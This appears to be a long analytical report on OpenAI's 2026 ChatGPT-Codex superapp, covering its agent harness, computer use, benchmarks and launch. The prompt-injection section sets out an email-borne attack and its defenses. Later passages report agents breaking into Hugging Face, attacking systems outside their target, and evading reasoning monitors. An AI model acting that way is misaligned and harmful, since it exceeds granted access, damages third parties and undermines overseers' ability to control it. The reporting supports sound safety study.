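1. **Gather context.** The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, the permission rules, the name of the current folder and the user's request.
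2. **Choose an action.** The model reads the prompt and requests a tool. Here it requests a command that displays the README.
3. **Check permission.** If the command would go beyond what the user has allowed, the harness pauses and asks.
4. **Call the tool.** The harness runs the command.
5. **Read the result.** The harness adds the contents of the README to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The model may now request a change to the file.
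6. **Stop.** The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. The message may report that the diagram is finished, or it may ask a question.

The prompt grows at every step. If the first prompt has *P* tokens, each step adds *k* tokens and the job takes *n* steps, the model has to read this many tokens in total:

nP + k × n(n − 1)/2

If the first prompt is 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the prompts for a 100-step job total 5.95 million tokens. Reusing stored calculations leaves only 109,000 of those tokens to process from scratch, but this works only if each new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order, which prevented the reuse. If a user changes the permissions during a job, Codex now adds a note at the end of the prompt instead of editing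 the beginning.

A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that preserves what the model needs to continue, a step called compaction.

These details can matter a great deal. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive tasks, and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on compaction and let the model keep its earlier reasoning. With those changes, the model also used about a sixth as many output tokens. The test is an unusually favorable case because the original setup threw away the model's reasoning after every move, as *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* (rickhigh) points out. The improvement also came from two settings in OpenAI's API, so it is evidence for managing context well rather than for the Codex code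 in particular.

### Memory, plugins and permissions

Codex can carry information from one job to the next. Once a conversation has been idle for a while, it writes useful facts, such as a user's preferences or the mistakes to avoid in a project, into files on the user's computer. It removes passwords and other secrets from these notes. The feature was off by default and at first unavailable in most of Europe, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

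ChatGPT had its own memory. On 4 June OpenAI began releasing a new version, Dreaming V3, which draws facts from a user's chats in the background and corrects outdated ones. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes it as a cloud layer on top of the local memory that Codex already had. So more than two months after announcing the superapp, OpenAI still had at least two memory systems instead of the single one Brockman had described.

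Plugins connect the agent to other services. A plugin can contain skills (written instructions for a type of task), connections to apps such as Gmail or Slack, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI models. OpenAI added more than 90 plugins to Codex in April, according to its *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). ChatGPT and Codex now share a plugins directory, which includes tools for editing spreadsheets and presentations (OpenAI's *Plugins*).

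OpenAI uses two separate controls to limit what Codex can do. The sandbox is an isolated environment, enforced by the computer's operating system, that determines which files a command can change and whether it can reach the internet. The approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask for permission. A user can tighten the default limits so that Codex only reads files, or remove both the sandbox and the approval requests. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for this design, since people who have to confirm every harmless step may stop reading what they approve.

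The sandbox protects programmers better than office workers. It covers the commands that Codex runs on the user's computer, including programs those commands start, but Bolin noted that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent that works mainly through email and company databases therefore does much of its work outside the sandbox. For these connections, OpenAI later added auto-review, in which another model checks important actions before they happen.

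### Why OpenAI built on Codex

OpenAI had already learned how to put one harness in several products. Codex began as a program that developers ran in a text window. When OpenAI wanted to add it to VS Code, a popular code editor, the team looked for a way to reuse the harness. The team's first attempt used MCP and proved hard to maintain, according to Chen (2026) in *Unlocking the Codex harness*. The team then wrote its own protocol for passing requests, progress reports and approval questions between the harness and the screen. By February the same harness ran Codex in the text window, the code editor, the web version and the new desktop app. Apple's Xcode and the JetBrains editors could use it too.

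The web version runs the harness on OpenAI's machines, so a job continues after the user closes the browser tab. A team with its own harness would have to build this again, along with caching, compaction and permissions. OpenAI hasn't published how much time its teams lost to this duplication, but Simo's complaint is easy to believe given how much work Bolin and Chen describe.

Separate teams can also hurt the model. *The Harness Hypothesis* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a June report in The Information that Codex did better than ChatGPT on agent tasks because one team built Codex's model and harness together, while ChatGPT's model and product teams worked apart. Developers who train a model with the tools it will later use can find where the two don't fit. In April, Brockman had similarly said that OpenAI was learning to treat the model and the product as one thing.

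He described the Codex app as "two things in one", a general agent harness and an agent that knows how to write software. OpenAI's employees were already using it for work other than programming. Someone on the communications team had connected it to Slack and email to go through feedback. Making Codex easier for non-programmers was therefore less work than building a new agent inside the old ChatGPT app.

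The April update gave Codex a browser, memory and the ability to operate other programs on the computer. "We're building the super app out in the open," Thibault Sottiaux, then the head of Codex, told reporters, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. In July an ordinary update turned the Codex app into the new, combined ChatGPT desktop app. People who had the old ChatGPT app, which OpenAI renamed ChatGPT Classic, had to download the new one. ChatGPT Work, the app's agent for office tasks, runs on the same harness as Codex, according to Hiner's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex*.

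### One task from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager wants a two-page report on whether her company is losing repeat orders because of late deliveries. The complaints are in her mailbox and the orders in a spreadsheet.

| Step | Product the ability came from |
|---|---|
| She describes the report she wants | ChatGPT |
| The harness collects her request, the list of tools and any relevant memories | Codex |
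| An email plugin finds 60 complaints about late deliveries | ChatGPT's app connections |
| The agent writes and runs a short program to match the complaints to orders | Codex |
| It opens the delivery company's website to check the dates of a strike | Atlas |
| It writes the report, adds a chart and checks the totals | Codex |
| She reads the draft and asks for a shorter introduction | ChatGPT |
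| The agent asks for permission, then emails the report to her team | Codex |

The agent loop is most useful when something goes wrong. For example, the program might match only 48 of the 60 complaints because 12 customers wrote from personal email addresses. The harness adds that result to the prompt, and the model can then request a search for order numbers in those 12 messages. A chatbot without tools could only have suggested the search to the manager. Giving the agent access to the mailbox is also risky, because a stranger's email could contain instructions that the agent wrongly follows, an attack called prompt injection.

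The browser is the hardest part of the superapp to trace to a single product. Codex got its own browser in April, and OpenAI has said only that the new features build on what it learned from Atlas.

OpenAI's finance team does a larger version of this job. It uses ChatGPT Work to find the month-end figures, put them in a spreadsheet, reconcile them and make slides. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says this cut the work from days to hours.

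### How unified is it?

OpenAI has merged the technology more completely than the interface. The desktop app still has a menu for switching between ChatGPT and Codex. Inside ChatGPT, the user chooses between Chat, for quick questions, and Work, for longer tasks. Chat and Work share a list of recent conversations, but Codex keeps a separate history, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Some models are available in Work and Codex but not in Chat.

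The division was more confusing at first. Work could run on OpenAI's servers or on the user's computer, but cloud conversations didn't appear in the desktop app. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and called it an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product. OpenAI has since made cloud conversations available on every device, while work with local files still runs on the user's computer.

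Users therefore still have to pick the right tool, though the superapp was supposed to make that unnecessary. OpenAI may have had good reason to keep the views separate, since programmers need to inspect code changes and most other people don't. It even lets developers open the app in Codex by default and keep the Codex icon.

### Does home use lead to work use?

OpenAI argued that people who use ChatGPT at home will want it at work. In its March announcement, it called its consumer audience the "front door" for enterprise use. An employee who already uses ChatGPT needs less training, and an employer may prefer a product its staff know. The superapp was meant to strengthen this effect by showing the agent to people who had come only to chat. In July, Codex had about 10 million monthly users and ChatGPT had about a billion, according to Hiner.

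Competition with Anthropic is evidence against a strong form of this argument. In March ChatGPT had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, yet Anthropic was winning most of the businesses that bought AI for the first time, so familiarity with a chatbot evidently wasn't enough. Developers who persuade their employer to buy a coding tool have already used it for the same kind of work, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a wedding speech learns little about whether to trust it with a month's accounts. The argument is more convincing for Work, which people can try on a real task before their employer pays for it.

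OpenAI can also reach businesses that don't want the superapp, because it publishes the Codex harness as open-source software that they can build into their own products. They still need a model, and most will presumably pay OpenAI for one. The harness can run other companies' models, but only through servers that support OpenAI's interface. Rickhigh argues that a company that builds its product around the harness would also have to rewrite much of the connection between the two in order to leave.

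### The case against one app

The best-known superapps are WeChat in China and Grab in Southeast Asia, and no app has reached a similar position in the United States or Europe. Meta added payments, games and businesses' chatbots to Messenger, and Elon Musk has promised to turn X into an "everything app", but most people in the West still shop, pay and order taxis in separate apps. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the feature that most resembled WeChat, failed.

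But a shopping and payments app is of little use until many merchants join, while OpenAI's plan depends much less on other companies. Office suites, which combine word processing, spreadsheets and email, may be a better comparison, and they have sold well in the West for decades.

Bundling can still make good products worse. Reece (2026), a software developer, wrote the day after the plan became public that he didn't love it, because Codex was excellent on its own and Atlas already felt cluttered. A shared harness also means that one bad change can now affect programmers and office workers at the same time.

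OpenAI developers Bonamy and Choi wrote in August that people often understand their work through a dashboard, map or timeline, and that an agent should improve those screens rather than replace them with "a universal chat box". Their sample application puts an agent next to a list of shipments. The user clicks on a delayed shipment to compare ways of recovering it, and must approve any new booking. Brockman had expected one broad app to make most specialized screens unnecessary. A shared harness could support either approach, but if Bonamy and Choi are right, much of its value will come from other companies' software rather than the superapp.

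With the superapp, OpenAI gave investors an appealing name for engineering work that was already under way. It made its fullest written case for the app in a funding announcement, where it promised to "capture more of the value" that agents create, so the app could look like a way to present a collection of products to investors as a plan. The timing of the engineering counts against this, because Chen had described the shared Codex harness eight weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI released the expanded Codex app about two weeks after it.

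### Anthropic's single app

Anthropic had combined its chatbot and coding agent in the Claude app before OpenAI announced its plan. When Kantrowitz asked what Anthropic had seen earlier, Brockman talked about the usability of OpenAI's coding tools and didn't claim that OpenAI had the idea first. Anthropic also had fewer products to combine. According to Vaughan, Anthropic treats Claude Code as the standard harness for its models and trains them to work with it.

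OpenAI's and Anthropic's products now look much alike. iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models* compared ChatGPT Work with Cowork. In both, the desktop app handles local files and deeper control of the computer, while the phone and web versions are better for starting a job or checking on it. One difference is that Anthropic hasn't made the Claude Code harness open source.

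Anthropic's success isn't strong evidence that customers want a single app. Claude Code won over programmers as a separate tool in a text window, and Anthropic extended it to office work only after it had become popular. OpenAI followed much the same order with Codex, first building an agent that programmers liked and then trying to make it useful to everyone else.

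## What can agents that operate a computer do, and what are the dangers?

Agents that operate a computer now do short tasks about as well as people do. On office work that would take a person an hour or two, they often get most of the steps right but usually don't finish the job. They can also do damage by making a mistake in someone's account or by following instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or email. The superapp needs to be able to operate a computer because plugins only work with software that has a connection for them, and plenty of office software has none.

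### How computer use works

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out a version of the agent loop in which the model works from pictures of the screen:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a click at a certain point, a scroll or some typing.
3. The harness carries out the actions in order.
4. It takes a new screenshot and sends that to the model.
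5. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions and writes an answer.

Suppose a user wants to change her delivery address on a shop's website. The model might request actions to click the address field, type the new address and click "Save". If the next screenshot shows a warning that the postcode is missing, the model can request more actions to fill it in.

On a web page, the harness can also give the model the page's underlying structure as text describing its buttons, links and fields. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text can reveal what a button is for when the picture doesn't, but it leaves out how things are arranged, which the picture shows.

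An agent can also call a program's API, which lets software exchange requests and replies without a screen. This is nearly always better when an API is available. To mark 200 invoices as paid, an agent could write a short program that sends the 200 requests and checks the replies, and the model would need to run only a few times. Through the screen, the agent has to find, open and save each invoice, and the model has to process more pictures. An API also normally returns a clear error when a request fails, whereas an agent using the screen has to notice the problem itself, for example that a pop-up has covered the button.

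But someone has to build each API connection, and the program's owner has to allow it. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that the practical attraction of GPT-6 Astra for businesses is that developers no longer need a separate integration for every application.

Agents can also mix the two methods. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 both to click on things and to write short scripts that control a browser, and it recommends scripts for repetitive work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 cost less, at about $25 a task compared with $34, but it did worse when an important detail appeared only on the screen. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence about the methods.

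### Why small errors matter

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does much better. If *e* is the chance of a mistake at each step, *r* the share of mistakes it repairs and *n* the number of steps, its chance of success is:

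(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

The table uses a 1% chance of a mistake at each step.

| Mistakes repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 74% |

The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may do every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result, while a click that misses its button often does no harm. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

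Still, the results of XLANG Lab's tests broadly fit the table. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of the tasks that would take around two and a half hours, and none of the models compared finished any of the longest ones. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

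Most failures happened because the models forgot a condition the user had set, missed a message that arrived halfway through, or guessed when they should have asked, and had little to do with clicking. Dong and colleagues studied different tests and also found that bad plans and poor checking caused more failures than trouble with the controls, so improving the models' vision won't be enough.

### From Operator to GPT-6.2

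OpenAI's first product of this kind was Operator, which it released as a research preview early in 2025. Operator controlled a browser running on OpenAI's machines. In July 2025 OpenAI combined it with deep research, its tool for writing long research reports, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The resulting ChatGPT agent could also run code and use services such as Google Drive. The agent mode in Atlas followed in October.

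Developers who wanted the same ability at first had to use a special model, which OpenAI shut down on 23 July 2026, according to Orgo, a company that rents out computers for agents. They no longer needed it by then, because GPT-5.4, released in March, could chat, write code and operate a screen. It was the first of OpenAI's general-purpose models with computer use built in. This fitted Brockman's argument for putting the company's compute into one line of models, since a better GPT model could now improve computer use as well.

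GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, compared with 70.9% for Atlas's agent mode. One customer tried the model on about 30,000 websites for paying property taxes and homeowners' association fees. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, up from 73% to 79% with earlier models. OpenAI chose this testimonial for the launch, and the task is narrow, but companies would gladly give such tedious work to an agent.

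OpenAI had also hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, by the time of Brockman's April interview. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that browses the web, manages files and operates programs on a person's computer. Brockman told Kantrowitz that working out how agents should fit into people's lives is a hard problem, and he praised Steinberger's vision and creativity. He said the hire was only partly about the technology. OpenAI seems to have wanted Steinberger's sense of what people would do with an agent at least as much as his code.

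When OpenAI launched Astra in September, Brockman told reporters that it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Fortune (2026) described the accompanying video of a man directing his computer by voice as seamless but staged. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding things on a screen, scoring 92.7% to Sol's 76.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right control in crowded professional software. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better computer use at a lower cost.

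### What the benchmarks measure

The main benchmark for these agents is OSWorld, which gives an agent a real desktop and checks the state of the machine when the agent stops. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. The benchmark's developers corrected faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed it OSWorld-Verified, according to the project's page, *OSWorld*. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, slightly above the human score of 72.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.5%.

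XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because two-minute tasks were a poor test of office work. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a company's written policy, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive while the agent works and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another AI model.

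OSWorld 2.0 produces two scores. According to Epoch AI, the binary score is the share of tasks in which an agent passes every check, and the partial score is the average share of checks it passes per task. Each task has about 27 checks. An agent that passes 26 of 27 but fails to submit the form gets most of the partial credit for that task but no binary credit.

| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score |
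|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, offline tasks | – | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks | – | 72.6% |

The Opus 5 figures, listed by Steel.dev, come from a run by Snorkel, which helped create the benchmark. OpenAI tested its two models only on the tasks that don't need an internet connection, and announced only partial scores, which include credit for unfinished tasks. Astra's partial score was 72.6%, but it probably finishes somewhat more than a third of tasks, since Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also finished about 32% with a partial score of 66.9%. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra was only 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5.

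For a business, the gap between the two scores can determine whether an agent saves money. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per attempt and finished 13% of tasks, or $196 per finished task. Claude Opus 4.8 finished more, but cost about $72 per attempt and $351 per finished task. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for $80. Newer models have changed these figures, and a half-finished claim may still save an employee time, though she has to find out which parts are right. Astra took less than half the human time in OpenAI's simulations, but checking its work would take up some of the time saved.

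The benchmarks' scoring is also sometimes wrong. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15% of those verdicts wrong. For OSWorld-Verified, 10 out of 57 were wrong. In eight of those 10 cases, the agent had solved the task in a way the checking software didn't recognize. The other two tasks were broken. One of them was to find the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

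If the same proportion of GPT-5.4's failures were recorded wrongly, its true score would be about four points higher. That is more than its lead over people, although faulty checks presumably lowered the human testers' score too. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they couldn't say how often the benchmarks pass an agent that has done the job badly. A small change in the setup can affect scores even more. OpenAI raised the OSWorld-Verified score of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% by giving it screenshots at their original resolution.

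### Prompt injection

The hidden instructions in a prompt injection can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same prompt, and it has to determine which instructions the user has authorized. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarize her email and one message contains an instruction to forward her latest contract to an outside address, the agent may follow it as if she had given it.

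OpenAI gave a similar example when it explained the risk in Atlas, and warned that because an agent can do many of the things its user can, the harm from a successful attack could be "just as broad", according to ITPro. Attacks of this kind have already threatened real products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract a company's data without the user clicking on anything.

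As one of several defenses, OpenAI trained an AI model to attack its own agents, ITPro reported, and the model can find attacks that take hundreds of steps. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, tells developers that the API checks screenshots for malicious instructions. OpenAI advises developers to run agents in an isolated browser and to block every website and action that the task doesn't need. It also wants agents to treat only the user's own words as permission, even if a message on the screen looks urgent.

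The last defense is to ask the user. OpenAI's guide sorts risky actions by how much say the user should have:

- **The user takes over** for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- **The agent asks every time** before it deletes data, sends a message, makes a payment or changes who can see a file.
- **Earlier permission is enough** for logging in to a site the user named, or for uploading a file.

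The agent should do as much safe work as it can, then ask the user for approval just before the risky step. OpenAI counts typing private information into a form as sending it, presumably because some pages can read a field before anyone presses "Submit". These rules limit the damage from an injection even when the model follows it, as long as approval fatigue hasn't led the user to agree without reading the request.

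The best recent figures are for GPT-6 Sol, which is in the same family as Astra. Cross reported that in OpenAI's October tests the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model, compared with 97.13% of indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in outside content. Agents that read email and web pages face indirect attacks.

In the tests, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If that rate held elsewhere, an attacker who sent a hidden instruction to 1,000 agents could expect about 29 to follow it. The true number might be lower if a confirmation request or another safeguard stopped the action, or higher because real attackers can keep changing their message until it works. OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

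In April Brockman said OpenAI's work on prompt injection had produced "really incredible results", and compared the attacks to phishing emails. The comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended, because people have been falling for phishing for decades. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be completely solved. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in a page or an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

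### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also do harm while trying to do what the user asked. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent correctly uploaded a software project but published a secret access key along with it. Another detected 398 megabytes of free space on the computer, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. A benchmark that checked only whether the task was finished could have given both full marks.

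OpenAI measures this with tasks it chose because they tend to provoke bad behavior. Astra did something unwanted in 2.4% of them, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Auto-review, the second model that checks important actions, cut the rate to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it tested competitors' models without any extra protections their products have, so the improvement from Sol to Astra is more informative than the comparison with Anthropic.

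OpenAI added monitors for Astra that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a job that looks unauthorized. But when OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. The company said it took this decline seriously and that monitoring can't replace a model that behaves well.

The worst known incidents involved research systems inside OpenAI, not the ChatGPT app that consumers use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

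The underlying tendency also appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers could use. OpenAI later built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it attacks anything outside its target. Sol, run without the safeguards in the customer version, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

### Credentials, records and responsibility

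Brockman told Kantrowitz that a model able to use a desktop can in principle do anything its user can do there. He added that companies still had to work out how agents should log in and how to track what they do. If an agent uses an accountant's login, it can approve any payment she can, and the bank's records will show her name. Giving the agent its own account with narrower rights would limit the damage it could do and distinguish its actions from hers.

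A useful audit trail has to include more than the agent's clicks. Dong and colleagues found that without screenshots, tool responses and times, it can be impossible to tell why an agent failed. A company investigating a wrong payment would need to see what was on the screen when the agent acted and whether anyone approved the step. Such a record would contain a lot of private information, which the company would have to protect.

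Brockman said users are responsible for their agents' mistakes. If someone's agent breaks a website and customers suffer, he said, "it's not really the agent's fault. It's your fault." He compared the user to someone who hires a general contractor to build a house. The owner can leave many details to the contractor, but should still care if they are wrong and should delegate more only as trust grows.

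That advice is sensible for a person with one agent and a draft to check, but it is harder to follow in the future Brockman has described, in which each user is the chief executive of hundreds of thousands of agents. If 100,000 agents each did one job a day and made a serious mistake once in 10,000 jobs, their owner would be responsible for ten serious mistakes a day and would have to find them among 100,000 jobs.

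Brockman's view also suits OpenAI, because it puts the responsibility on the customer. An employee who approves a payment after reading the details can fairly be blamed for it. She has a better excuse if the agent obeyed a hidden instruction that she never saw and OpenAI's training and filters missed. Brockman was talking about how people should behave, and courts may divide legal liability differently. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it was accountable even by his standard. On 16 November, California sued the company over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

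## What did OpenAI release, and how was it received?

OpenAI released the superapp in July 2026, about a month later than Brockman had predicted, and was still combining its parts in December. Reviewers found the product confusing even when they liked the agents. Subscribers also complained about usage limits, which OpenAI changed five times in less than five months.

### From the April update to the July launch

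In his April interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman expected the complete version within a couple of months. The pieces arrived in this order:

| Plan in March and April | What OpenAI released | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can use any program on the computer | Computer use in Codex for Mac, then Windows | 16 April, 29 May |
| An AI that remembers chats, coding and office work | Memory in Codex, then a new memory in ChatGPT | 16 April, 4 June |
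| An agent for people who don't program | Codex plugins for particular jobs, then ChatGPT Work | 2 June, 9 July |
| One desktop app for chat, coding and browsing | The new ChatGPT desktop app | 9 July |
| No need to pick a tool first | A trial that joins Chat and Work | 24 November |

The first pieces were mainly for programmers. In April OpenAI added a browser to Codex for developers testing websites on their own computers, and said it would later extend the browser to the rest of the web. In May Codex gained a "goal mode", in which the user describes a result and how to recognize success, and the agent keeps working toward it. For businesses, OpenAI previewed shared agents that could, for example, turn customer feedback into a ranked list of tasks. The agents were free until 6 May, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*.

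OpenAI pitched Codex to people who aren't programmers on 2 June at an event called "Intelligence at Work". In *OpenAI Codex Knowledge Work Expansion*, rickhigh described the event as the moment a coding tool became a platform for analysts, sales teams and bankers. New plugins adapted Codex to jobs like these. Users could also mark up a result to request changes, and a preview of a feature called Sites let them turn their work into a small website.

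OpenAI had planned a desktop app in March, but it also brought its tools to phones and the web. From 14 May people could use a phone to start and supervise Codex jobs running on their Mac. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT Work launched on phones and the web, though only for Plus and more expensive plans. Free and Go users had to use the desktop app.

ChatGPT Work takes a goal, divides it into smaller steps and can spend hours on them, producing documents, spreadsheets, slides or websites. It can also run on a schedule. For the launch, OpenAI quoted a marketing executive at Zapier, a software company, who had used it to review thousands of sales leads a month and find where follow-ups broke down. She said this revealed potential sales worth seven figures.

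In August OpenAI let Work start a job when something happened in another app, such as an email arriving. It also let Plus and Pro users send the agent to websites that require a login. The user types the password into a screen that the model can't see, and the agent asks before it completes a payment or reservation. This deals with part of the credentials problem Brockman had raised in April. But the agent still acts through the user's account, and the session may stay open for later jobs.

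The launch got mixed reviews. *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) announced that the "long-awaited super app is here". A headline in the newsletter Spyglass said it "doesn't yet hit the mark" (listed in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*).

OpenAI took a week to address the confusion Willison had pointed out over where Work conversations appeared, releasing an update on 16 July. ChatGPT had also been slow to load long conversations on the web because it fetched each one all at once. OpenAI changed that in August.

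### What happened to Atlas

On the day it launched Work, OpenAI announced that its Atlas browser would end on 9 August, less than ten months after its release. Users could export their passwords and cookies to the ChatGPT desktop app and their bookmarks to Google's Chrome. They had to manually save anything they wanted from their open tabs and browsing history.

Atlas's main abilities survived in three places:

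- **The desktop app** has a built-in browser that the user and the agent can both work in.
- **A browser extension** puts ChatGPT in a sidebar in Chrome, where it can answer questions about the page on the screen. At the end of August OpenAI extended it to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, though the Opera version has no sidebar chat.
- **A cloud browser** on OpenAI's machines lets Work use websites when the user is on a phone or the web.

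In *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, Bonifacic (2026) argued that OpenAI had changed its strategy rather than given up on the browser market. Bonifacic is right about agents. Atlas had launched only for Macs, while the desktop app also runs on Windows and, since August, on Linux. People can now use the agent without changing browsers.

It is less convincing about ordinary browsing. OpenAI told its users to move their bookmarks to Chrome, which suggests that it no longer hopes to replace Chrome. It seems to have stopped competing for everyday uses such as reading the news or checking the weather, and kept the part of Atlas that helps an agent finish a job. OpenAI can now reach more people, but it depends partly on browsers that its competitors control.

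### Who used Codex and Work

Nearly all the public figures on use come from OpenAI, and they count Codex:

| Date in 2026 | Weekly Codex users | Use outside software |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | About 800,000 | – |
| End of March | More than 2 million | – |
| 16 April | More than 3 million | – |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | About 20% of users were not developers |
| 9 July | More than 5 million | More than 1 million people used it for other work |

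The February figure of about 800,000 is an estimate. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that use had grown more than sixfold since the desktop app appeared that month, and 800,000 is about a sixth of 5 million. The users in the April figure were described as developers, so that count may have left out some people.

Growth was very fast until June. Growth after that is unclear because OpenAI repeated the 5 million figure five weeks later. It may have reused an old number, or growth may have slowed just before the launch. The July figures also came out on the day Work was released, so they don't measure how many people adopted it.

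The two figures for use outside software measure different things. OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) counted users by occupation and found that the number of analysts, designers, bankers and others outside software was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. In July, the company counted people by what they did with Codex, so its figure could include a programmer who used it to make slides.

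OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported higher growth rates. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex each week rose 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold in organizations. Both groups started very small. If there were about a million such users in June, there would have been only 5,000 to 7,000 the previous August. Inside OpenAI, where many people outside engineering had already tried Codex, the increase was twelvefold.

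Still, a million people using a coding agent for work other than coding is a better result than OpenAI had with its earlier agents. Neither Operator nor ChatGPT agent was ever widely used, according to *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, a profile of Sottiaux. He said they came "too early", because the models were so unreliable that OpenAI had to restrict what they could do. But a million is only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's audience, so in July the superapp had not yet turned many chatbot users into agent users.

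### Dots and the September event

On 29 September, OpenAI announced more than 20 products and features at DevDay, its annual developer conference. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, noted that the company was facing scrutiny over safety at the time. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models was still in effect that day.

The main new product was the dot, an agent that keeps working between conversations. Users can already schedule work, but a dot is more like an assistant with a continuing job. A user gives it a name and a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. Each dot has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers, so it keeps working after she closes her laptop. It can handle several projects at once and connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to 凤凰网's *一文速览OpenAI DevDay，欢迎来到Agent时代*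 (2026). The user can write to it or phone it, and it contacts her when it has news or needs a decision.

In *Vibe Check*, a review for the technology publication Every, Shipper (2026) described both the appeal and the problems of his dot. It sorted his email and Slack messages so he could deal with them without opening his inbox. When he was changing a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't read. Within days it had become his main way of using ChatGPT.

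He still called it "too buggy for me to recommend now". It dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often couldn't connect to the browser inside the app. He got confused about whether the dot should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a separate conversation, and the dot mixed them up too. He had tested it for a few days before the launch and expected OpenAI to fix many of the bugs within a week or two. The confusion may last longer, since it comes from having three places to do the same work.

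At first, OpenAI offered dots only to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, and excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Using them was free for the first month. In late October, American Pro users began getting the option to text their dots.

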